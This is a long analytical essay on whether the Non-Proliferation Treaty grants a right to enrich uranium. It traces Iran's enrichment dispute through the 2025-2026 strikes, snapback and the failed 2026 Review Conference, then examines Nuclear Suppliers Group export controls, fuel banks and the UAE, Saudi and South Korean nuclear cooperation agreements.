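On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 deal and reimposed heavy sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Two weeks later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands, including that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. The Obama administration had also denied that Iran had a right to enrich, but had accepted that it would do so.

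### Iran's rise to 60%

Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them in steps. It exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit in July 2019. In January 2020, after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, it announced it would no longer observe the deal's limits on enrichment. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Talks with the Biden administration failed to restore the deal.

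Iran first justified no longer performing its commitments by citing the deal, which recorded that Iran would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop. It later cited Article IV, arguing that once the deal's 3.67% cap on enrichment no longer applied, only the NPT remained, and the NPT sets no percentage.

That is correct about the percentage, but the right still covers only "peaceful purposes", and Iran had little civilian use for 60% uranium, though it mentioned medical isotopes. MP-IDSA, the Indian defence institute, describes the enrichment as both a protest and a negotiating tactic, which fits the timing better than the medical explanation does. Holding uranium as leverage is hard to call a peaceful purpose, even though the uranium is not a weapon.

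By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, 184.1 kilograms enriched to up to 20%, and about 6,000 kilograms enriched to up to 5%. A bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which can be made from roughly 40 kilograms at 60%. Iran's 60% stock was therefore enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Enriching each bomb's worth of 60% uranium to weapons grade would take only about 100 more separative work units. The 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed at Natanz could do that in eight or nine days, not counting the time to rearrange the cascades. Reviving the deal's limit on centrifuges would no longer keep Iran a year from a bomb unless Iran also diluted the 60% uranium or sent it abroad.

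### The talks of 2025

The United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025, mediated by Oman. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, first said on television that Iran did not need to enrich above 3.67%, which implied a cap. A day later he said that Iran must eliminate its enrichment programme, and by May he was ruling out even 1% of an enrichment capability. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal in early June.

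Iran says the demand was illegal. Its ambassador in Vienna, Najafi (2026), told the 2026 Review Conference that the United States "publicly and explicitly forces Iran to fully abandon the exercise of this inherent right". Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claims more broadly that any measure meant to hamper the fullest exercise of the right, even partly, is a material breach of the treaty.

Demanding that Iran permanently give up enrichment may be unreasonable, but it does not breach Article IV. Paragraph 1 prevents anyone from using the NPT to take away a party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, but a party can still accept stricter limits in another agreement, as Iran did in 2003 and 2015. Iran has a much stronger argument against the use of force that followed.

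### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA (2026) reports that it stopped verification when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reminded its Board on 13 June that IAEA members had long ago declared attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

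The strikes began one day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) considers it impossible to know whether Iran would otherwise have cooperated more, but notes that the timing lets Iran argue that it hardly had the chance.

Rahimi Majd (2025), an Iranian diplomat, told a General Assembly committee that the strikes violated Articles III and IV of the NPT. Neither article mentions force, so Iran would have to read Article IV as Kelsen might, as imposing a duty on everyone not to prevent peaceful nuclear work. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force is a firmer basis for the complaint. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) relied on that ban when it asked the Review Conference to condemn attacks on safeguarded facilities.

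The American government told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Self-defence before an attack requires at least that the attack be imminent. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, which makes imminence difficult to show.

### Snapback, and why Russia and China reject it

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback, the process for restoring the earlier UN sanctions on Iran. Under resolution 2231, any participant in the 2015 deal could start this process by notifying the Security Council of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, which would help restore the sanctions, but could not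 use its veto to stop their return.

A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the fifteen votes on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months won no more votes a week later. The Europeans and the United States hold that the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 came back into force on 28 September.

Russia, China and Iran do not accept this. They argue that the Europeans could not invoke the deal's penalties because they had broken the deal themselves, by failing to deliver the promised trade and by keeping missile sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. They also say that the Europeans skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 in any case.

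The complaint about European conduct has some merit on grounds of fairness, but the wording of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, because the notifying state's own belief that Iran is in breach is enough to start the countdown to restoring sanctions. The Europeans had also opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. The argument about expiry depends on the other objections, since the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned.

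The Europeans were in a better position than the United States had been in August 2020, when it tried to use the same procedure two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen Council members objected then, usually on the grounds that the United States was no longer a participant.

Snapback gave the demand for zero enrichment a legal basis that the NPT does not provide. If snapback was valid, Iran must again suspend all enrichment. But the earlier Security Council resolutions require suspension only until other governments have confidence in the programme, whereas Pompeo and Witkoff wanted enrichment to end permanently.

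The Security Council has been unable to enforce the sanctions as one body. The United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2026), a record of the Council's meeting on 9 June 2026, shows that members had to vote on the agenda before they could discuss the committee that oversees the sanctions. Eleven voted in favour. Russia and China could not veto the discussion because the vote was procedural, but they can decline to apply the sanctions.

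### The war of 2026

In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere, because its plants had been attacked. By then the two governments were arguing about whether Iran could start again.

Iran and the United States resumed talks in early 2026. On 26 February Oman's foreign minister reported significant progress and said that consultations would continue the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Trump said the aim was to ensure that Iran did not obtain a nuclear weapon. The strikes killed Khamenei. In late April Najafi put the number of civilians killed at more than 3,400, including 168 children at a primary school in Minab. In a note on an IAEA draft resolution, Iran (2026) counted at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026.

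On 19 March, three weeks into the war, Iran sent the Review Conference a working paper on Article IV (WP.21). The paper, as quoted by MP-IDSA, calls peaceful nuclear energy "a fundamental objective that must be upheld without any condition or discrimination". It says that the right to it covers enrichment and reprocessing, and that measures against proliferation should not hamper developing countries in exercising that right.

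Iran held this position before the war. Its *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), an earlier working paper with a similar title, placed the right among the treaty's fundamental objectives. The phrase "without any condition" misstates the treaty, since Article IV requires conformity with Articles I and II. WP.21 also cites the final documents of 1985, 2000 and 2010 in support of enrichment, but their language on fuel-cycle policies does not declare a right to enrich.

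American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad in April for more than 21 hours, then returned to their earlier positions on enrichment. On 2 May the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that Trump was dissatisfied with Iran's latest proposal.

In early December, the tenth month of the war, the United States still wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely, and the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil, was not open. On 5 December António Guterres, the outgoing UN secretary-general, suggested a trade at the Doha Forum in Qatar. Iran would reopen the strait, and the United States would accept Iran's right to enrich for civilian purposes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. Guterres presented the idea as a way to prevent the war from escalating, according to Carrión (2026) in *Guterres propone permitir a Irán enriquecer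 uranio*.

If Iran instead agreed to give up enrichment under bombardment, the agreement might not hold in law. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A later Iranian government could argue that the agreement was void for this reason. American negotiators who want a lasting ban therefore have a legal as well as a political reason to offer terms that Iran could plausibly have accepted in peacetime.

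### The Review Conference of April and May 2026

The parties to the NPT met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, during the war. Iran wanted them to declare that concerns about proliferation "shall not, in any way, restrict" the right to develop all aspects of peaceful nuclear technology.

Britain's delegate, by contrast, told the committee on peaceful uses that the NPT "does not confer a standalone right to uranium enrichment" or reprocessing, and asked that the outcome document reflect this, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). She denied that this narrowed Article IV. Her wording is compatible with the conditional reading.

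China told the same committee that non-proliferation should not come at the expense of the right to peaceful use. Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right be justified under the treaty and reviewed periodically by the parties. The proposal would have given governments a regular forum for contesting such limits, which the NPT now lacks.

The conference adopted none of these positions and ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. The dispute that contributed most to the failure was over language about Iran, not Article IV. The final draft contained a paragraph, still in brackets, stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected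 that a passage on the attacks against its facilities had been removed.

Iran had already accepted a similar sentence in the 2015 deal, where it reaffirmed that "under no circumstances" would it "ever seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran was evidently objecting to being the only country named and to the omission of its attackers. "Never" also goes a little further than the NPT, which binds a state only while it remains a party.

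*International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (soldierofthepen blog, 2026) compares the successive drafts, which show what each government gained and lost. The first draft noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian facilities and expressed concern about the Board's finding against Iran, but neither passage survived. The last draft urged all parties not to attack nuclear facilities "devoted exclusively to peaceful purposes". The word "exclusively", which was not in the second revision, would have let an attacker argue that the appeal did not cover a site with any suspected military use.

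Iran gained a sentence in the later drafts saying that inspectors should apply safeguards in a way consistent with Article IV. This mostly repeats what Article III already requires.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to a decision, so no government had to block it in public. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the American delegate saying that his government had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the main cause of the failure. It adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked a smaller decision on how the parties review the treaty.

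Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the last day, is less sure that Iran alone prevented agreement. Other disputes could also have blocked the text, which many of the treaty's usual supporters by then thought too weak to care about. The scope of Article IV did not change. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### "Three point something percent"

Guterres also said in Doha that members of the NPT had the right to enrich uranium up to "three point something percent". *UN chief recognizes Iran’s right to enrich uranium under NPT* (2026), from the Iranian state television channel Press TV, presented his remarks as a victory. The next day Iran's mission in Vienna said he was wrong and that the treaty sets no cap on peaceful enrichment. It gave as examples 20% uranium for making radioisotopes and higher levels for powering ships.

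Guterres did not explain the figure. Analysts in an Al Jazeera article, reposted by the Dominican Republic Post, thought he might have meant the 3.67% cap in the 2015 deal. That is the most likely source. He may also have been thinking of ordinary reactor fuel, which needs uranium enriched to about 3%. The two explanations are close, because a 3.67% cap lets a state make reactor fuel and little else.

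Iran's mission was right that the NPT sets no 3% ceiling on enrichment. According to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), it added that no other binding international instrument sets one. This is literally true but omits the Security Council's resolutions, which set the ceiling at zero if snapback was valid.

| Source of the rule | Limit on Iranian enrichment | Position in December 2026 |
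|---|---|---|
| NPT | No percentage, but only for peaceful purposes and under safeguards | In force |
| 2015 deal | 3.67% for 15 years | The United States left in 2018, and Iran no longer observes it |
| Security Council resolutions of 2006 to 2010 | No enrichment until the Council is satisfied | In force according to the United States and the Europeans, lapsed according to Russia, China and Iran |

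Guterres had therefore presented a figure from an abandoned deal as a rule of the treaty. He had been more careful on 1 December, when he said only that Iran should keep the right to enrich for peaceful purposes under reliable international control, according to RIA Novosti's *Генсек ООН заявил, что Иран должен сохранить право на обогащение урана* (2026). A cap near 3.67% is a sensible compromise between zero and 60%, but Iran would have to agree to it.

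Iran also has trouble meeting a condition in its own position. In May its UN mission said that the law does not restrict the level of enrichment "so long as it is conducted under the IAEA's" supervision, "as was the case with Iran". The mission used the past tense, and inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's uranium enriched to 60% since the strikes of June 2025.

### The bill to leave the treaty

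Iran's parliament responded to the first strikes by passing a law, effective July 2025, that suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In late March 2026, lawmakers fast-tracked a bill to leave the NPT, according to Iranian media reports cited by MP-IDSA.

The government has distanced itself from this. Araghchi said in July 2025 that Iran remained committed to the treaty and its safeguards agreement. A month after the reports about the bill, Najafi promised the Review Conference that Iran would work towards a "balanced, substantive, and concrete" final document. In December, Iran was still arguing as a party to the treaty when it corrected Guterres about what the treaty allows.

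Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Two attacks on its nuclear sites would give Iran a better case than North Korea had when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Iran probably gains more from threatening to pass the withdrawal bill than it would from passing it. Leaving the treaty would do little to support a right to enrich. Iran would no longer need Article IV, because the treaty would no longer limit it, and its safeguards agreement would end, but the Security Council's orders would still bind it. Iran could also no longer claim to be a treaty member wronged by others, and its enemies would take the withdrawal as proof that it wanted a bomb.

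### What attacks do to a right held under safeguards

A state that accepts safeguards tells inspectors where its nuclear plants are, which also reveals their locations to potential attackers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no guarantee against attacks on those plants, and before 2025 few governments had needed to consider whether it should.

The main precedent favoured the state under attack. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in resolution 487 and recognised Iraq's "inalienable sovereign right" to peaceful nuclear development. Najafi complains that neither the Council nor the IAEA's Board issued even a verbal condemnation of the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. He also faults Grossi, which is a little unfair given what Grossi told the Board on the first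 day.

A commentary in Iran Daily, an Iranian government newspaper, argues that other states may conclude from the attacks that staying below the weapons threshold "provides neither reassurance nor protection". The newspaper has an obvious interest in making this argument, but Iraq's history supports it. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear effort into a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

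For most countries, it is fair to reply that the lesson applies only to states like Iran, which had hidden sites, failed to answer inspectors and enriched uranium far beyond its civilian needs. Japan and Brazil enrich uranium under safeguards, and nobody threatens to bomb them. But this reply does not cover Ukraine, which was not in breach of its safeguards agreement when Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia power plant in 2022. Mukhatzhanova (2026) observes in *Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* that two nuclear-weapon states have now attacked safeguarded facilities in two non-nuclear-weapon states.

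The attacks also reduced what outsiders could learn from safeguards. Before 13 June 2025 the IAEA could state to the tenth of a kilogram how much 60% enriched uranium Iran had declared. Afterwards outsiders had to estimate where it was. An analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited by MP-IDSA, suggests that Iran may have moved much or all of it to Isfahan before the strikes. Iran says it has given inspectors access to every undamaged facility they asked to visit, but this does not account for the uranium at the bombed sites, which is enough for about ten weapons.

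## Supplier controls and the Non-Aligned Movement's objections

Iran's claim to enrichment led to Security Council orders and then to war, but for most governments that want nuclear technology, the obstacle is getting export licenses from the states that make reactors, fuel and centrifuges. Since the 1970s those states have agreed among themselves what to sell and on what terms, without amending the NPT. A buyer that rejects their terms remains free to develop the technology alone, but gets little from the promise of exchange in paragraph 2 of Article IV.

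### Tighter terms after India's test

Article III forbids parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states met in Vienna under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to agree on which equipment this rule covered. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) notes that they kept their group informal and its decisions non-binding. Selling an item on their list triggered safeguards on that sale, but not on all the buyer's other nuclear activities.

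In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. India had promised to use this help peacefully, and said that the explosion was peaceful. Seven supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). They included France, which had not joined the NPT either.

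The group published its first guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines, suppliers were to exercise "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to forbid buyers to enrich uranium above 20% in a supplied plant without the supplier's consent. American officials had already been pressing countries to limit such trade case by case. In 1976 they persuaded South Korea, by then an NPT party, to cancel its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. American suspicion was justified, because South Korea was secretly exploring nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not forbid France to sell the plant under safeguards.

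The United States went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear activities a condition of American exports. The act also tightened the terms for cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists nine such terms. For example, a partner needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material obtained through the agreement, and the United States may demand its exports back if the partner tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement.

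Congress applied the 1978 Act to existing contracts as well as new ones. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's reactors at Tarapur for thirty years, but it stopped because India would not accept the new safeguards. France took over the supply in 1982. India was outside the NPT and could not complain under Article IV, but other importers could see that a foreign legislature might change the terms of their fuel supply during a reactor's life.

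The NSG adopted the American rule only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) recounts that the group also began to control dual-use equipment that year, and that its members began telling each other which licences they had refused. The rule had exceptions for existing contracts and for safety. Russia relied on the safety exception to send fuel to Tarapur in 2001, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

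In 2011 the group replaced "restraint" with specific criteria for enrichment and reprocessing exports. Suppliers should sell this technology only to a state that:

- belongs to the NPT, complies with it fully, and is not the subject of an IAEA report to the Board about a breach of its safeguards obligations;
- follows the group's guidelines and has effective export controls of its own;
- has given the supplier's government assurances about peaceful use, permanent safeguards and resale;
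- has brought an additional protocol into force or, "pending this", applies other appropriate safeguards with the IAEA, which may include a regional inspection system.

An additional protocol is a voluntary agreement that lets IAEA inspectors visit more places and ask for more information, so they can look for undeclared work as well as check declared material. The 2011 text's provision for a regional system suited Argentina and Brazil, NSG members that inspect each other and have not adopted the protocol. Under the 2011 text, suppliers should also prefer "black box" plants, which the host country can use without learning how the centrifuges work.

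### The suppliers' defence

The NSG now has 48 member governments. They adopt guidelines by consensus, but the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides its own export licences. Members argue that common rules make trade easier because sellers can trust that their exports will not be used to make nuclear weapons and that competitors will not win contracts by applying looser controls.

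The suppliers mainly argue that Article IV's promise to facilitate exchange does not oblige any state to sell any particular item. The United States maintains that each supplier may judge whether a sale serves the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France argued in 2004 that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items, though it also warned the NSG against "unduly stringent rules" for those items. The treaty does not contain the French distinction between sensitive and non-sensitive technology. The drafting history supports the American position, which does not depend on that distinction.

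Suppliers also say they rarely refuse anyone. In a 2022 document quoted by Maletta and colleagues, the NSG states that "few NPT parties" have been refused listed items and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. In 2022, EU members refused 813 export licences for dual-use goods of all kinds, representing 0.04% of the EU's exports by value. Goodman likewise finds little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed developing countries' rights.

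These figures offer limited reassurance. The NSG neither collects nor publishes data on licences, so outsiders cannot check its statement. The European percentage compares refusals with all exports, including cars and wine, so it would be tiny under almost any policy. Neither figure counts buyers that never applied because they expected a refusal.

For reactors, isotopes and medical equipment, the suppliers are probably right that their controls are not the main obstacle to peaceful use. Maletta and colleagues report that research on why civilian nuclear power programmes succeed or fail mostly points to domestic politics and money. Enrichment is different, because the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the main centrifuge plants exported in the past thirty years all went to nuclear-weapon states (China, France and the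 United States).

The legal defence is weaker for joint refusals than for individual ones, because a buyer refused by one seller can look elsewhere, but an agreement among nearly all capable sellers can close the market. Even if no state is obliged to sell centrifuges, a joint policy of never selling them to a party in good standing would be hard to reconcile with a promise to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange". The 2011 criteria largely avoid this problem, because an importer can read them and try to meet them. The outright ban on new customers that the United States proposed in 2004 would not have.

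### The Non-Aligned Movement's case

Indonesia presented the movement's position to two committees of the Review Conference on 4 May 2026. In the committee on peaceful uses, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) claimed a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle" and said that each state defines its own energy policy. It called on the conference to "reject any restrictions" on the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. It also complained of politically motivated restrictions by individual governments and of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes", evidently a reference to the NSG.

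In the committee on safeguards, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) called the IAEA the "sole competent authority" for verifying that states meet their safeguards obligations, and called the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires, the "universal standard". On this view, once a state has such an agreement, a supplier should not demand an additional protocol or rely on its own suspicions.

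The Non-Aligned Movement explains the reasoning behind these claims more clearly in an earlier working paper, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019). The paper points out that the treaty requires only that safeguards cover transfers, and does not restrict them according to their "sensitivity". Importers accepted safeguards in 1968, and suppliers have since added further conditions without asking them. The movement wants "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements", with control arrangements open to every state.

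This is a fair objection to how the suppliers made the rules, but it does not establish a right to buy. Article III forbids exports without safeguards, but it does not oblige suppliers to export when safeguards are in place. A company that declines to sell a centrifuge is making a commercial and political choice, not ruling that the customer has broken the treaty. Suppliers also want assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, and the IAEA cannot give it under a comprehensive safeguards agreement unless the state also has an additional protocol.

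The movement accepts some conditions of supply. The 2019 paper describes safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities as a "necessary precondition" for new supply arrangements with non-nuclear-weapon states. The NSG adopted that rule in 1992, and the NPT parties endorsed it in 1995, but they have never endorsed making an additional protocol a condition of supply. The movement seems to object more to being left out of writing the terms than to their strictness.

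The movement is stricter than the NSG about sales to states outside the NPT. In 2026 it called for a "total and complete prohibition" on nuclear transfers to such states unless their facilities are under safeguards. In 2008, at American urging, the NSG had exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities, although India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty. The exemption allowed India access to the same reactors and fuel as NPT parties that had given up weapons. It is the best evidence for the movement's charge of discrimination, and the NSG's usual answer, that its rules rest on objective non-proliferation standards, does not explain it.

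### Members who act otherwise

The movement adopts its statements by consensus, which hides differences among its members. India, a member that is outside the NPT, benefits from the exemption that the movement's NPT parties oppose. Pakistan, also a member outside the NPT, complains that the NSG gives India special treatment. Indonesia, which spoke for the movement in May, has had an additional protocol in force since 1999. South Africa belongs to both the movement and the NSG.

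Four members of the movement, Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, also submit joint papers on the treaty with Japan and other suppliers through the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. Brazil, an observer in the movement, enriches uranium and has chaired the NSG. Brazil refuses the additional protocol partly on the grounds that the nuclear-weapon states have done too little to disarm.

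Views differ within supplier countries too. China joined the NSG in 2004 but increasingly repeats the movement's criticism, arguing that governments use export controls as a geopolitical tool. *Strengthening Global Non-Proliferation Architecture to Facilitate Peaceful Use* (2010), from a taskforce of the Japanese research institute JIIA, concludes that Article IV should cover access to fuel-cycle technology. It favors setting criteria for access over denying it, because denial would not stop a state from building plants at home or acquiring the technology secretly.

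### Fuel guarantees in place of enrichment

A state that wants to enrich only because it fears losing its fuel supply should have no reason to do so if that supply is reliably guaranteed. American legislators applied this reasoning in the 1978 Act, which required the president to seek an international fuel authority. The authority, which was never created, was to guarantee fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own.

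President George W. Bush revived the idea in February 2004. He proposed that the NSG sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that already had full-scale working plants, and that suppliers guarantee fuel to states that renounced both technologies. This would have permanently fixed the list of fuel-making countries. Canada, which exports uranium and might have wanted to enrich it before export, also opposed a ban. Within a few years Argentina, Australia and South Africa were all considering or reviving enrichment. They had various reasons, which may have included a wish to start before new restrictions shut them out.

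The fuel bank that the IAEA eventually set up does not require states to renounce any rights. The IAEA's Board approved it in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six countries abstaining, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Its funding of about $150 million came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and from the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. The bank is in a metallurgical plant at Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan and received its uranium in late 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large power reactor once.

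A state can buy from it if it meets four main conditions:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it cannot buy the uranium commercially or by arrangement with another government;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA has found no diversion and has no safeguards problem concerning it before the Board;
- it pays the market price in advance, so that the IAEA can replace the uranium;
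- it uses the uranium only to make reactor fuel, and does not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement.

No government is known to have bought anything from the bank, but that does not mean it has failed, since it is insurance against a rare event. The commercial market has been reliable for most customers, and Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. The bank offers limited protection, however, because it supplies enriched uranium gas rather than finished fuel. A manufacturer must still turn the gas into fuel assemblies for a particular reactor, and few companies can do this for any one design. A supplier that cut off a customer for political reasons could cut off the assemblies too.

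Many states refused to give up enrichment permanently in return for such guarantees, partly because most of them had never had their fuel supply interrupted and so had little to gain. States whose supply had been interrupted, such as India at Tarapur, had learned to distrust suppliers' promises. Iran had a similar experience with Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company. It invested in the company in the 1970s but never received any enriched uranium from it.

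The other reason was the precedent. The International Peace Institute (2010) noted that governments sometimes saw fuel-supply proposals as an attempt to erode Article IV rights. The movement still insists that states decide by consensus on any multilateral approach to the fuel cycle, which would give every participant a veto. In May 2026 it extended the concern to small modular reactors, compact designs that manufacturers hope to build in factories. It said these should not create "implicit expectations or new benchmarks" that disadvantage developing countries. Presumably it fears that suppliers will offer reactors with fuel service included, and then be suspicious of any customer that wants its own fuel plant.

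### Three bilateral bargains

Some governments have got more by negotiating alone than the multilateral schemes offered. The United Arab Emirates signed a 123 agreement with the United States in May 2009, in which it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. It also adopted an additional protocol. American officials came to call this combination the "gold standard".

That December it hired a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. The design included American technology, so the project needed American export approval. The four reactors now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Iran spent far longer developing enrichment and has opened one power reactor, which Russia fuels. If the peaceful-use right is meant for generating electricity, the Emirates gained more by not exercising all of it.

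In an agreed minute to the 2009 agreement, the Emirates also secured a commitment that their terms would be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another such state gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for consultations on amending the agreement.

Saudi Arabia held out for better terms. In 2008 it told the United States that it intended to buy its fuel on the international market. By 2023 its energy minister was planning for the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel exports. The two governments signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Al-Monitor (2026) describes the agreement as a deal for American reactors that lasts about thirty years and is worth tens of billions of dollars.

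The agreement describes how Saudi Arabia could get an enrichment plant but does not give it one. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5%, and to 20% after a further study. Enriching to 20% is most of the work of producing bomb material. One option is an American-built black-box plant. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia may pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support it.

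Saudi Arabia also avoided the additional protocol. It accepted extra IAEA inspections, but only at sites where it works with the United States. The Arms Control Association points out that inspectors would apparently gain no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere in the country. This gap is serious because the crown prince said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

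An enrichment plant on these terms would be hard to reconcile with the NSG criteria, which the United States itself promoted. American officials could argue that the special inspections count as other appropriate safeguards, since the IAEA's Board must approve them. But the guidelines accept such safeguards only "pending" an additional protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt one. The American government's assessment also found that Saudi Arabia lacks the comprehensive export controls that the criteria require.

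The day after the signing, President Trump wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material" and that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel (American Nuclear Society, *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*). Neither condition is in the text that the administration sent to Congress on 24 August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026) predicts that the agreement will enter into force later that month, but says the incoming Democratic majorities could make it difficult to carry out.

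South Korea had less freedom to bargain because it built its nuclear industry on American technology. In a 1992 declaration with North Korea, it promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants, a promise North Korea broke. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allows it to enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20%, but only if a joint high-level commission agrees. Japan, by contrast, has advance American consent to reprocess its spent fuel. In November 2025 the United States declared that it "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses, subject to the 2015 agreement and American law. This is a political commitment, and South Korea still needs American consent.

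| State | What it accepted | What it received | Position on enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No enrichment or reprocessing at home, and an additional protocol | American approval for four South Korean reactors, and consultations if a neighbour gets better terms | Renounced in the 2009 agreement |
| Saudi Arabia | Extra inspections at joint sites, and a two-year study before any enrichment | Access to American reactors, and a possible American-built enrichment plant | Possible up to 5%, and later 20%, with American agreement |
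| South Korea | American consent before enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material | Technology for a large reactor industry, and a commission that can approve enrichment | American support in principle since November 2025, but consent still required |

### Selling an inalienable right

A government can keep a right and promise not to use it, just as an employee who signs a confidentiality agreement keeps freedom of speech but owes the employer silence on certain subjects. This distinction explains how the Emirates could be "forgoing the right to enrichment", as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it, even if "inalienable" means that a right cannot be given away, as MP-IDSA suggests. In their 2009 agreement with the United States, the Emirates promised not to enrich, but they still have whatever Article IV gives them. If they broke the promise, the United States could end cooperation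 and demand its exports back, but no other government could complain under the agreement. If the agreement ended, the NPT would allow the Emirates what it allows any other party.

The Non-Aligned Movement's 2019 paper protects the right of states to develop a full fuel cycle "if they so decide", so a state may also decide against it. The movement objects when suppliers make renunciation a general condition of trade, and it is right that consent then means less, because a promise is voluntary only if the buyer has other suppliers to choose from. Saudi Arabia had alternatives, since it had invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and no NSG rule requires reactor customers to renounce enrichment.

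American policy is harder to make consistent. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States has often denied that there is a right to enrich. Yet American negotiators have spent years offering other governments valuable cooperation in return for promises not to enrich. The negotiators could reply that a clear promise is worth having when the law is disputed. But the more they offer for it, the more other governments will conclude that they have a right to enrich and can trade it away.

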